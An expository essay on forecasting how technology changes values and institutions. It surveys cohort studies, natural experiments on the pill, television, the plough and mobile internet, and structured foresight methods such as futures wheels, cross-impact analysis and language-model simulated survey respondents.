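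### Which arguments each side can use

In 2019 Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and his colleagues explained why some moral positions might have stronger arguments behind them than others. Their theory builds on the finding that liberals judge moral questions mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Arguments about harm and fairness can therefore persuade both groups, but the other kinds persuade mainly conservatives. They predicted that positions that are easy to defend on grounds of harm and fairness would gain support in both groups, and that liberals would adopt them first.

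A position's advantage is how much better arguments about harm and fairness fit it than they fit the opposing position. Supporters of same-sex marriage, for example, can say that a ban is unfair to couples, while opponents rely more on tradition and purity. The researchers measured this advantage by giving people a list of general arguments and asking which ones could justify each side of an issue. In 44 years of American polling, positions with an advantage gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a larger advantage gained it faster.

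People may find more good arguments for a position once it has become popular. Later studies partly address this concern, because liberals and conservatives gave almost identical ratings, as did people in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel. But researchers collected all of these ratings after most of the opinion change had happened. A stronger test would use today's ratings to predict the next twenty years. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues and found support for the mechanism.

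The theory predicts little about subjects on which both sides can appeal to harm, such as abortion. Cohorts don't help predict opinion on abortion either. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* (2026) found only minimal differences between American generations. National opinion instead became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, more conservative again in the early 2000s, and then gradually more liberal.

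Discussion also has to be free enough for people to hear the arguments. Strimling told Nautilus that the process "can't work unless people are actually discussing it" (*Is the Psychology of Greta Thunberg's Climate Activism Effective*). The recent fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage is a problem for the theory, because the arguments on each side have hardly changed. Four years may be too short to count against a theory about change over decades, but a forecaster who relied on it in 2022 would so far have been wrong about Republican opinion.

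### How many children people will want

As Iklé noted, population forecasts depend on how many children people will want, so governments have been forecasting one kind of preference for decades. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates applied throughout her childbearing years. It reflects how many children people want, but also how many they can afford and whether they are postponing births.

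South Korea's statistical office has badly misjudged this rate. Its central projections compare with the outcomes as follows.

| Published | Projected fertility rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Rising from 1.24 in 2015 to 1.38 by 2065 | 0.72 in 2023 |
| 2019 | Lowest point of 0.86 in 2021, then a recovery to 1.27 | 0.81 in 2021, 0.72 in 2023 |
| 2021 | Lowest point of 0.70 in 2024, then a recovery to 1.21 | 0.75 in 2024 |
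| 2023 | 0.68 in 2024, with a later recovery to 1.08 | 0.75 in 2024 |

Statisticians projected in 2016 that the rate would rise slowly, but it fell by 42% in eight years. All four of their projections assumed an eventual recovery, which is a reasonable guess if birth rates are low mostly because people are having children later. After two projections that were too high, the statisticians projected too low a rate for 2024.

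They might have done better by looking at views of marriage, since few South Koreans have children outside it. In the office's own social survey, the share of people who said one should marry fell from about 65% in 2010 to 52% in 2016. Marriages then dropped from about 303,000 in 2015 to 192,000 in 2022. But the survey would not have been enough on its own, because that share stayed at around half from 2016 to 2022 while the fertility rate fell by about a third. High housing costs and long working hours may have stopped people from having children they wanted.

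Few social forecasts have better data than these. The office knew almost exactly how many women of each age there would be, but its forecast had a large error within a decade because it misjudged what they would do.

### Slow surveys and fast technology

Projecting values from cohorts assumes that adults mostly keep their views, that the next cohort will continue a known pattern, and that whatever shaped earlier cohorts will shape later ones in the same way. It also ignores migration, which brings in adults who grew up elsewhere. These assumptions have held well enough for many attitudes since 1972, but they failed for attitudes toward same-sex relationships after 1991.

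Cohort replacement is also slow. Even in the invented example, where the newcomers differ from the oldest group by 50 points, average support rises by only 0.8 points a year. AI capabilities are now changing greatly within a single year, and GSS waves are two years apart.

If AI affects values mainly through childhood, adult surveys will take a long time to show it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and children who were five then won't be old enough for the General Social Survey until about 2035. If AI instead changes adults' minds, surveys could detect the shift within a few years, but a cohort-based projection would not have predicted it.

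## Natural experiments on earlier technologies

Surveys can show when a change in values happened, such as Americans' growing acceptance of same-sex relationships, but usually can't show why. To find out what effect a technology had, researchers need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

In a drug trial, researchers decide at random who takes the drug. Roosevelt Forward's *Abortion and Economic Policy, Part II* (2025) points out that nobody could ethically have done that with abortion in the early 1970s. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a change in the law, gives a technology to some people earlier than others. If the reason for the earlier access is unrelated to those people's values or plans, researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the technology.

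The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences. Suppose yearly births per 100 women fall from 12 to 9 in a region that gets television, and from 11 to 10 in a region that doesn't. The estimated effect of television is

(9 − 12) − (10 − 11) = −2.

This assumes that, without television, births in the first region would also have fallen by one. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether births in the two regions moved in parallel before television arrived.

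### The contraceptive pill

The United States approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. By 1965, 41% of married women under 30 who used contraception were taking it. Most single women under 21 had to wait, because doctors needed a parent's consent to prescribe it to a minor and most states set the age of majority at 21. An 18-year-old could legally get the pill without a parent's consent in nine states in 1969 and in 30 by 1971.

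States lowered the age of majority mainly because of the Vietnam War, which had strengthened the case for letting 18-year-olds vote. The change gave young single women access to the pill at different times in different states, for reasons that had little to do with contraception. Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, used these differences in timing to study marriage and careers. They first checked that the laws had affected use of the pill, and found that in 1971 unmarried women aged 17 to 19 were 36% to 40% more likely to have taken it in states with permissive laws.

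The pill's direct effect is to prevent pregnancy. Goldin and Katz used a simple model to show how this could change women's careers. In the model, a woman can marry now, or train for a profession and marry later. Her career would add *a* to the value of the marriage, but each partner loses *λ* by waiting, partly because they must abstain from sex or risk a pregnancy. She waits if *a* is greater than *λ*. The pill lowers *λ*, so some women who would have married early now train first. Women with poor career prospects may be worse off, because men start to prefer wives with better prospects.

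Goldin and Katz tested whether access to the pill reduced early marriage among 60,714 female graduates born between 1935 and 1957. Laws permitting access reduced the share who married before 23 by about two percentage points, from an average of 41%. That share fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, and the pill could explain 24% to 37% of the fall, depending on how they measured access.

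Goldin and Katz's estimate for careers is larger but less certain. The share of female graduates working as doctors or lawyers rose by 1.7 points between 1970 and 1990, and they attributed 1.2 to 1.6 of those points to the pill. But they compared women born in different years instead of women in different states, so anything else that changed between those generations could have contributed. Feminism was also growing, and they called it the hardest rival explanation to assess.

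Bailey's *More Power to the Pill* (2006) applied the state comparison to women at all levels of education. She found that access to the pill before 21 made women 14% to 18% less likely to become mothers before 22, and raised the share of them in the labour force at ages 26 to 30 by about 8%.

Later researchers have challenged much of this. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, rechecked the statutes, court rulings and newspapers, and disagreed with Goldin and Katz about when teenagers gained access to the pill in 27 states. Minors had also often gained the right to consent to abortion at about the same time as the pill. When she separated the two, she found that the pill had little or no effect on early marriage or motherhood. Legal abortion reduced the share of women marrying before 19 by 4.1 percentage points, or by 5.5 points where minors could consent to it. She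 suggested that the pill made each sexual relationship less likely to lead to pregnancy but more teenagers had sex, so the number of pregnancies hardly changed. Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, reached the same conclusion in the journal that had published Goldin and Katz.

The evidence that the pill changed women's work and education has also weakened. Cragun's *Effects of Confidential Access to Oral Contraception in Late Adolescence* (2025) found no evidence that access to the pill changed women's earnings or labour force participation, and traced the earlier findings to a restriction in the statistical model. Deneault found that an apparent effect on college completion did not hold up under newer methods.

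The newer methods deal with a problem in studies of laws that spread from state to state. The standard regression partly compares states that have just changed their law with states that changed it earlier. If the effect in the earlier states is still growing, they make a poor comparison group, and the regression can give the wrong answer. *A Tale of Two Studies* concludes that many older studies of legal changes need reappraisal for this reason.

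The dispute continues. Deneault also found that states which legalised abortion early were already changing differently from other states, which casts some doubt on using those laws in this way. *The Multigenerational Effects of Legal Access to the Pill on Infant Health* reports that teenagers' access to the pill led to healthier births two generations later, apparently because the first generation postponed motherhood. Overall, the evidence that the pill changed sexual behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it changed marriage or careers.

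Some people foresaw that birth control would matter. Bailey quotes H. G. Wells, who predicted in 1931 that within a hundred years the birth control movement would be "the most influential of all time". A forecaster in 1960 could have guessed that reliable contraception would let women marry later, whether or not it was the main cause of later marriage, but would probably also have expected fewer births outside marriage. Those births increased, and *The Paradox of the Pill* (Beauchamp and Pakaluk, 2014) tries to explain why. It would have been even harder to predict that young single women would get the pill partly because of a war.

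### Soap operas in Brazil

Television's first-order effect is to let households watch programmes at home. In Brazil, the share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991. Over the same period, the total fertility rate fell from 5.8 to 2.9 children per woman, although the government had no policy of reducing births and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives.

Most Brazilians watched the Rede Globo network's evening soap operas, or novelas. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) compared areas that received Globo's signal early with areas that received it late. They also recorded the families in 115 novelas, where 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one.

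*Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (Conversable Economist, 2012) describes a study which found that Globo's television signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or about 5% of the average. Over the 35 years from age 15 to 49, that adds up to about 0.18 fewer children per woman. The signal's effect was similar to that of an extra 1.6 years of education. By the study's estimate, the signal accounted for about 7% of the fall in fertility.

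Globo tended to reach richer areas first, where families were already smaller. But politicians awarded broadcasting licences largely as favours to allies, which makes it less likely that Globo was simply expanding into areas where births were already falling. In an earlier version of the paper, La Ferrara and colleagues showed that fertility began to fall only after the signal arrived. They found no effect among women under 25 but a clear one among older women, which fits other evidence that Brazilians had smaller families mainly by stopping having children earlier.

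The novelas themselves seem to have mattered, since the arrival of a second network, which showed imported programmes, had no significant effect on births. Parents also named children after characters. In areas with Globo, the 20 most popular baby names had a 33% chance of including the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. This shows that parents were paying attention, though choosing a character's name is a much smaller decision than having one child fewer.

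The study has two other weaknesses. The census recorded births but not attitudes, so it doesn't show whether parents had fewer children because their view of the ideal family changed or because they wanted money for the goods they saw on screen. La Ferrara and colleagues also used a kind of regression that statisticians now distrust when a treatment arrives in stages, although their check on births before the signal arrived is somewhat reassuring.

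Brazil's military government promoted television to unite the country and control political information. It was more interested in populating remote regions than in limiting births. Many writers at the television network Globo opposed the regime and wanted to spread new ideas about women and freedom, but they didn't campaign for smaller families. Characters had few children partly because a drama about four or five families becomes unmanageable if each is large. A forecaster would have had to know the scripts and guess that viewers would copy the small families, which the writers had chosen partly for convenience.

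### Cable television in India

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied attitudes directly by repeatedly surveying the same people in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, when 21 of the villages got cable television. In those 21 villages, women became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more autonomy, and more girls enrolled in school. Women had fewer births, mainly because they waited longer between children.

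Jensen and Oster found that some of these changes were as large as the differences between women whose schooling differed by about five years. If the results are right, adults can change some of their views on women's roles within three years. That is much faster than cohort replacement, and faster than most of the lasting changes that Kiley and Vaisey found among American adults.

The main reason for caution is that only 21 villages gained cable. Cable operators chose the villages and may have favoured ones that were already changing, though Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends don't explain their results. Women may also have learned from television which answers sounded modern. This could explain part of the change in reported attitudes, but less easily the changes in school enrolment and births.

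In a replication study also titled *The Power of TV*, Iversen and Palmer-Jones note that cable exposed rural households to different and often more progressive norms. A forecaster might therefore have predicted the direction of the change by knowing what was on Indian cable, but not by knowing only that villages would get television.

*The Media or the Message* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Burkina Faso in which the effect of receiving a radio depended on what local stations broadcast. In the trial, 1,500 women received radios, and 8 of 16 local stations broadcast a family planning campaign for two and a half years. In areas without the campaign, women who received a radio became 5.2 percentage points less likely to use contraception and more conservative about gender. In areas with the campaign, use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage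 points.

### The plough

Some effects of technology last much longer than any survey. In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that the plough had shaped ideas about men and women. Its first-order effect was to let farmers prepare more land. Women could farm with a hoe, but controlling a plough and the animals pulling it takes strength and is hard to do while looking after small children. Where people adopted the plough, men did more of the fieldwork and women more of the work at home, and people then came to regard this arrangement as proper.

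In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested whether ancestral plough use influenced modern gender roles. They matched anthropologists' records of each ethnic group's traditional farming to its modern descendants. In countries where people's ancestors used the plough, the share of women in the labour force was about 15 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar countries. People there were also more likely to agree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

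Societies that already restricted women might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, the economists used differences in soil and climate. Wheat and barley benefit greatly from ploughing, while sorghum and millet benefit less, so geography partly determined which societies adopted the plough. The economists also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Those whose ancestors had ploughed supported gender equality less than others who had grown up in the same country.

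This is strong evidence that the attitudes are inherited, but weaker evidence that the plough created them. Neighbouring societies share religions, laws and histories as well as farming tools, so they are not fully independent. The economist Morgan Kelly showed in 2019 that many studies of ancient causes get impressive results partly because they ignore this dependence. Casper Worm Hansen and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2015, finding less equal gender roles in societies that had farmed for longer.

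Someone watching the first ploughmen might have guessed that men would take over farm work, but would have found it almost impossible to predict what the ploughmen's descendants would think thousands of years later, after they had left farming.

### Mobile internet

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied a much faster change, the spread of third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which let people use the web and watch video on their phones. They combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. When a region went from no coverage to full coverage, confidence in the national government fell by roughly six percentage points.

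People seem to have lost confidence in their governments because they learned more about them. The effect appeared only where governments did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where they censored newspapers and television. After corruption scandals, people in regions with 3G were more likely to think their government was corrupt. In European elections, 3G reduced the vote for governing parties and increased it for populist opposition parties, but not for other opposition parties.

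Phone companies choose where to build, and might prefer regions that are changing politically for other reasons. As a check, the economists used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks. This works only if lightning doesn't affect confidence in government in some other way, such as by causing frequent power cuts that people might blame on the government. Regional comparisons over several years also support the finding, so it doesn't depend on lightning alone.

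In 2008 a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that voters would learn more about corruption and trust corrupt governments less, but predicting which parties would benefit would have been harder. These results also concern opinions about particular governments, which can recover after an election, and don't show that people changed their views on democracy.

### Generative AI so far

Economists have begun to use similar designs to study generative AI, mostly to measure its effects on work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced agents gained the most. Customers also became more polite to agents who had the assistant, which is about the closest the study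 comes to measuring a social effect.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average changes of more than about 2%. The data predate the far more capable systems of 2026.

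Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT blocked there in April 2023, which created a brief natural experiment. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered as many people found ways around the block.

All three studies measure output, pay or hours, so they can't show whether generative AI is changing marriage, schooling or moral views. Researchers have run randomised trials of how chatbots affect opinions, but a trial doesn't show what happens when a technology reaches a whole town.

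A natural experiment on AI and values would be hard to find. The television network Globo took more than twenty years to cover most of Brazil, so researchers could compare areas it reached early with areas it reached late, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in most countries on the same day. Researchers can compare heavy users with people who rarely use it, but people choose how much to use it, and the two groups may have had different values to begin with. Blocks on access and staged releases in schools or workplaces are more promising, provided that someone measures attitudes before they start.

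### When everyone gets it at once

Even a perfect natural experiment measures only the difference between people who have more of a technology and people who have less. Suppose a new contraceptive reduces early marriage by ten percentage points in the states that allow it, and by eight points elsewhere by changing fashions and job opportunities nationwide. Comparing the states would give an effect of two points.

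Goldin and Katz recognised this problem. Their calculations removed any change that affected all women born in the same year, and they thought some of the pill's effect had probably been removed too. People told them, for example, that admissions committees began to take female applicants more seriously once the pill was common. A law school in Massachusetts receives applications from many states, so if its committee took women more seriously, women from states with strict laws would benefit too. Women who never took the pill could also marry later without running short of possible husbands, because other people were delaying marriage.

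The comparison can also exaggerate the effect of a technology. If a chatbot helps some people write better job applications, they will get more interviews than people without it. That advantage disappears once every applicant has one, because employers still have the same number of jobs to fill.

Changes in institutions are the hardest to study with natural experiments, because institutions often change only when most people have the technology. If a few schools let pupils write essays with AI, those pupils still sit the national exams, and a researcher can compare their results with those of pupils at other schools. But if every school allows it, the exam board may abolish the essay for everyone, leaving no unaffected schools for comparison.

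## Structured methods for anticipating moral and institutional change

Researchers can study a natural experiment only once some people have the technology. To anticipate its effects earlier, forecasters can use several methods that futurists and philosophers have developed since the 1960s. Some help a group list possible consequences, while others help it estimate their probabilities or map the values a society might come to hold. Hardly anyone has checked whether these methods make forecasts more accurate.

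### The futures wheel

Jerome Glenn invented the futures wheel in 1971 as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education. As Glenn (2021) describes it in *The Futures Wheel*, a group leader writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks what follows from it. The answers go in a ring around the centre. The leader then tells the group to forget the original trend or event and name the most likely consequences of each item in the ring. These form a second ring, and the group can continue to a third or fourth. Afterwards the group reviews the wheel and corrects whatever looks unrealistic. Some leaders add an item only if everyone finds it plausible.

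An item's ring shows how many steps it is from the centre, so an item in the second ring is not always a second-order social change. If the car is in the centre, exhaust fumes might be in the first ring and asthma in the second, but fumes can cause asthma without people changing their habits.

One of Glenn's example wheels starts from smaller and cheaper communications devices. The consequences it lists include information overload, more international trade and greater awareness of other cultures, which match the smartphone's effects fairly well. None concerns courtship, childhood or elections. Glenn drew the wheel to illustrate the method, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast, but it shows that a group can trace consequences for two steps without reaching any effects on the family or politics.

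Glenn was dissatisfied with the original wheel for a similar reason. Economists, for example, would naturally list economic effects and might neglect cultural ones. He developed a second version, in which the group must list consequences in each of several areas chosen in advance, such as politics, culture, psychology and education. Trainers have used it since the late 1970s, though far less than the original. The second version is better for finding neglected social changes. For example, if Daniel Bell had had to write something under "family" in 1967, he would have been less likely to leave women out of his account of where change would come from.

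A futures wheel usually has no dates or probabilities, and it can contain opposite predictions. A wheel by the futurist David Snyder for the US National Security Agency included both "more control" and "less control", as consequences of different items. Glenn thinks this can be useful, because it shows that managers could react to the same event in different ways. But nobody can score a forecast that includes both outcomes. Items in the outer rings are also less likely to come true than they look, for the same reason as in Ogburn's chain from the tin can to the birth rate.

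Benckendorff (2008) tried the futures wheel on the future of tourism with three groups of students and academics, each with 8 to 11 people. They rated 62 trends for importance and certainty, then spent 100 minutes building wheels from the 11 or 12 they had rated most important and least certain. The three groups produced 559 items, and no chain of consequences went beyond five steps. Benckendorff found the method quick and easy to learn, but recommended using only five or six trends because people get tired. He did not check which consequences came about.

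### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis deals with probabilities. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) traces it to 1966, when he and Olaf Helmer asked whether forecasters could use their beliefs about how future events affect one another. They first turned the idea into a card game, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away to mark its centenary. In 1968, Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed it on a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles.

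The analyst chooses a set of events, usually between 10 and 40. Experts estimate the probability that each event will happen by a certain year. Then, for each pair of events, they estimate how likely one would be if the other happened.

Suppose a technology has a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. An institution has a 70% chance of changing if the technology arrives and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability that the institution changes is

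0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40.

A forecaster who ignores the link and judges the institution as if the technology weren't coming would estimate 20%. That is half the correct figure, even though the technology will probably not arrive.

The same arithmetic can expose inconsistent beliefs. If a forecaster gives the technology a 40% chance and the institutional change a 20% chance overall, the probability of the institutional change given the technology can't be more than 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50%. A forecaster who had put it at 70% would have to revise at least one of the three numbers. Gordon considers this kind of learning one of the method's main benefits.

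When there are many events, analysts use a computer program. It picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the other events. It repeats this until every event is settled, which gives one possible future. The program generates many such futures, and the share in which an event happens becomes that event's new probability. Analysts can then make one event certain and see how the probabilities of the others change.

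Gordon's illustration suggests a flaw in this procedure. He uses made-up figures in which chemical companies have a 20% chance of declining returns on conventional research, or 40% if governments intervene more in innovation. When he makes the intervention certain, the program raises the chance only to 29%. The other three events also move about half as far as the estimates imply. This is probably because the program decides events in random order, so about half the time it decides whether returns decline before it reaches the intervention. In the example of the technology and the institution, the same procedure would give the institution roughly a 55% chance of changing once the technology was certain, although the forecaster had said 70%. Deciding the technology first would avoid the problem.

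The method is also laborious. With *n* events, experts must make *n*² − *n* estimates of how one event affects another, which is 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon remarks that experts are likely to tire before they finish. The estimates also cover only pairs of events, so they can't represent a change that requires two others together. For example, exam boards might abolish the essay only if AI writes well and nobody can detect its writing.

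### Little testing

Cross-impact analysis is more accurate than ordinary forecasting only if people judge conditional probabilities better than overall ones, and Gordon concedes that this is unproved. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, reports that very few scenario analysts have used cross-impact analysis or probabilities at all. Most write their scenarios intuitively, and the early scenario planners at Shell insisted that scenarios should never include probabilities.

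Scenario writing has had little more testing. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, few of which have been tested for effectiveness. A review by the European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the benefits often claimed for scenarios, though the limited research suggested they can help organisations make more robust decisions.

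Some researchers object to experiments on these methods because a laboratory removes the complexity that scenarios are meant to deal with. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that researchers can still test particular parts of the process. For example, they could randomly assign groups to Glenn's original wheel or his second version, ask both for probabilities, and score them ten years later. The result would show whether listing cultural consequences makes people better at predicting them.

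### Technomoral scenarios

Futures wheels and cross-impact tables can include moral change, but they don't show how it happens. In 2010 the Dutch researchers Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding published a method for writing scenarios in which technology and morality change each other. The writer first describes current moral views and practices in the area, then introduces a new technology and works out what people would argue about. Next the writer chooses a plausible way for the argument to be settled, and that settlement becomes the starting point for the next technical step.

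To make the arguments realistic, writers can draw on Swierstra and Arie Rip's 2007 catalogue of arguments that tend to recur in debates about new technologies. Supporters promise benefits and critics doubt them, and both sides appeal to rights, fairness and ideas of a good life. Critics often warn of a slippery slope, while supporters say people will get used to the technology as they did to earlier ones.

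Suppose a cheap sensor can record everything a frail person does at home. At first most people think an adult's home is private. Some families install the sensor anyway, and people argue over whether children may watch their parents. Legislators settle the controversy by requiring the parent's consent. Ten years later a better sensor can predict falls a week in advance. By then people are used to being watched with consent, so they argue about whether refusing is irresponsible. A forecaster who judged the second sensor by the moral views of the first decade would not anticipate this argument.

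Boenink and her colleagues applied the method to medical nanotechnology and the rules for experimenting on people. They wanted to widen the moral imagination of people debating the technology and didn't claim to predict the outcome. Their scenarios don't assume fixed values, but the writer chooses how each controversy ends, and another writer could choose differently. Three rounds of controversy with two plausible settlements each produce eight possible endings.

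In 2023 the philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra listed six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and practices. The mechanisms concern how people make decisions, relate to each other and perceive situations. The table illustrates each one.

| Mechanism | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Adding options | The pill let couples have sex with little risk of pregnancy |
| Changing the cost of a decision | Online payment makes it easier to give to distant strangers, and harder to excuse not giving |
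| Enabling new relationships | People become attached to chatbots |
| Changing burdens and expectations within relationships | Parents expect a child with a phone to answer it |
| Changing the balance of power in relationships | The plough gave men more control over producing food |
| Changing perception | Ultrasound pictures encourage people to see a fetus as a baby |

One technology can work through several of these at once, and the effects can conflict. A phone lets teenagers arrange to meet without their parents knowing, but it also lets their parents track them. A forecaster can't tell from the list which effect will be stronger. Its items would be useful headings for Glenn's second version of the futures wheel, since they cover relationships and power, which people thinking about devices can easily miss.

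### Axiological futurism

Danaher had earlier proposed a broader subject, axiological futurism, the systematic study of how human values could change. In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), he observes that studies of future risks often expect great technological change but little change in values. Long-range forecasts usually draw a similar complaint, but he applies it to research on AI risk in particular. He does not think researchers can predict which future will occur, and he wants them to explore a range of possible ones.

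An "axiology" in his sense has four parts: a list of what is good and bad, a view of who or what deserves moral concern, a ranking of these, and a view of what people should do about them, such as protecting a good thing or producing as much of it as possible. The set of all combinations is the "axiological possibility space". A society moves through this space when it adds or drops a value, widens or narrows the circle of beings it cares about, or changes its priorities. The abolition of slavery can be seen as widening that circle or as changing the ranking of people already inside it.

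Danaher groups the methods for studying this space into three kinds. Logical methods set out the different forms a value can take. For example, the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini sorted theories of political freedom by whether the mere possibility of interference makes someone unfree or only actual interference does, and by whether justified interference counts. These two distinctions give four kinds of freedom. If a chatbot company could censor its users but never does, its users are free on some of these views and unfree on others.

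Causal methods use history, comparisons between cultures, and experiments to investigate what makes values change. Collective methods help people from different disciplines work together. In a group that Danaher organised, members wrote down many ideas separately, discussed and criticised them, and then agreed on a list of research questions. He thinks none of them could have produced the result alone, but he had no comparison group.

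In 2023, Björn Lundgren suggested two amendments, arguing that axiological futurists should pay attention to disagreement about values and that their work has implications for how philosophers study value in general. The first matters a good deal for forecasting. If half a country strongly supports same-sex marriage and half strongly opposes it, placing the country at a single point in the space would make it look moderately supportive. A forecaster might then miss the likely conflict over the law.

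### Energy as a cause of changing values

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that a society's source of energy shapes its values. In his account, foragers own little and can't rely on finding food every day, so they share and dislike hierarchy, but accept a fair amount of violence. Farming without machines needs a lot of heavy labour and a settled order, so farming societies come to regard slavery and inherited rank as proper. They also value female chastity, because men want to pass land to their own children. Fossil fuels can support large, mobile societies with specialised jobs, whose members favour political and gender equality and strongly disapprove of violence, but accept considerable inequality of wealth.

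Morris describes simplified types, so a single exception doesn't refute him. Classical Athens, for instance, gave every male citizen a vote, although it lived by farming and kept slaves. But the exceptions can be large, as with Saudi Arabia, which uses more energy per head than Sweden and has much more restrictive views of women's roles.

In a reply included in the book, the classicist Richard Seaford argued that Morris had read the assumptions of a modern capitalist society into the past. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in another reply, distinguished the values a society holds from those people ought to hold, and argued that Morris explained only the first. People who condemn slavery think it is wrong, not merely unsuited to an economy with engines. Her objection weakens the theory less as a forecast, because a forecaster needs to know only which values people will hold. The novelist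 Margaret Atwood, also replying in the book, worried about what would happen if the energy supply failed.

The theory's main weakness for forecasting is that it explains change over centuries. American energy use per person has been flat or falling since the 1970s, while the share of Americans who see nothing wrong with same-sex relations has risen almost fivefold. Morris can explain why an industrial society might be more open to such a change than a farming one, but not why it happened after 1990. He also has only three main types of society to compare, and he knew their values before he proposed the explanation.

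### A map of three intelligences

Danaher borrows Morris's approach but replaces energy with intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems in different environments. He draws a triangle with a type of society at each corner. The first relies on individual intelligence and values freedom, responsibility and self-reliance. The second relies on group intelligence and values solidarity and common ownership. The third relies on machines for the important thinking and values leisure, play and abundance. Real societies lie inside the triangle, and investing in one kind of intelligence moves them toward its corner.

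The map implies that a country that hands more thinking to machines will come to value self-reliance less. Surveys could test this, although it would be hard to tell which change came first. The map would not have helped much in forecasting the past sixty years, because changes in women's roles or in attitudes to homosexuality have no obvious place on it. Danaher concedes that the map is too simple, that it depends on a single technological cause, and that it seems to overlook identity politics. He also assumes that people will remain the main objects of moral concern, because he thinks this is more feasible in the short to medium term than a society centred on machines.

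Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, objects that the full space of possible values is too large to be useful, and that Danaher has no clear test for excluding far-fetched ones. Danaher gives the example of a world whose only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster proposes that researchers consider only "realistic possibilities", which are changes that are compatible with what we know and have some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. This test excludes the knee-scratching world because it has no such support.

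Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on existing lists of goods. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, so an older list would not have included it. Values can also disappear. English people once attached great moral importance to whether a child's parents were married, and now hardly any do. Hopster suggests looking for the problems societies will face, since moral rules often develop in response to them. He also suggests studying whether signs such as moral disagreement come before a change.

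Hopster recommends that researchers who want to guide the design of a technology start with the value changes that would do the most harm, then ask whether these are realistic. He takes the idea from climate science. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rated a collapse of the Atlantic current system this century as highly unlikely, but planners still need to consider it because the damage would be so great.

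This advice works less well for values than for the climate. People in 1950 and in 2026 would agree that a flooded city is a disaster, but many people in 1950 would have listed the acceptance of homosexuality among the most harmful possibilities. A forecaster who looks for harmful changes in values has to judge the harm by today's values. The realism test is also hard to apply. In 1967 same-sex marriage had almost no legal precedent, so a strict forecaster might have excluded it. A more lenient one could have pointed to a mechanism, such as civil rights arguments spreading from one group to another, but the same reasoning could have justified many changes that never came.

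### Simulated respondents

A newer way to study a population's values is to simulate a poll with a language model. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 60-year-old Baptist woman in Ohio, asks it to answer a survey as she would, and repeats this for thousands of descriptions. Unlike mathematical models of changing values, which represent people with equations, a language model draws on what similar people have written.

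How well a model predicts people's answers depends on what researchers ask for. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a model use each transcript to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey. The model was 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, for example, the model would get about 68% right.

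In a less encouraging 2025 study, Olivier Toubia and others at Columbia University built "digital twins" of Americans from detailed personal data and compared the twins' answers with the real people's in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simulated people based only on demographic facts. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, though the personal details did improve it. The twins did worse on political questions than on personality and social ones.

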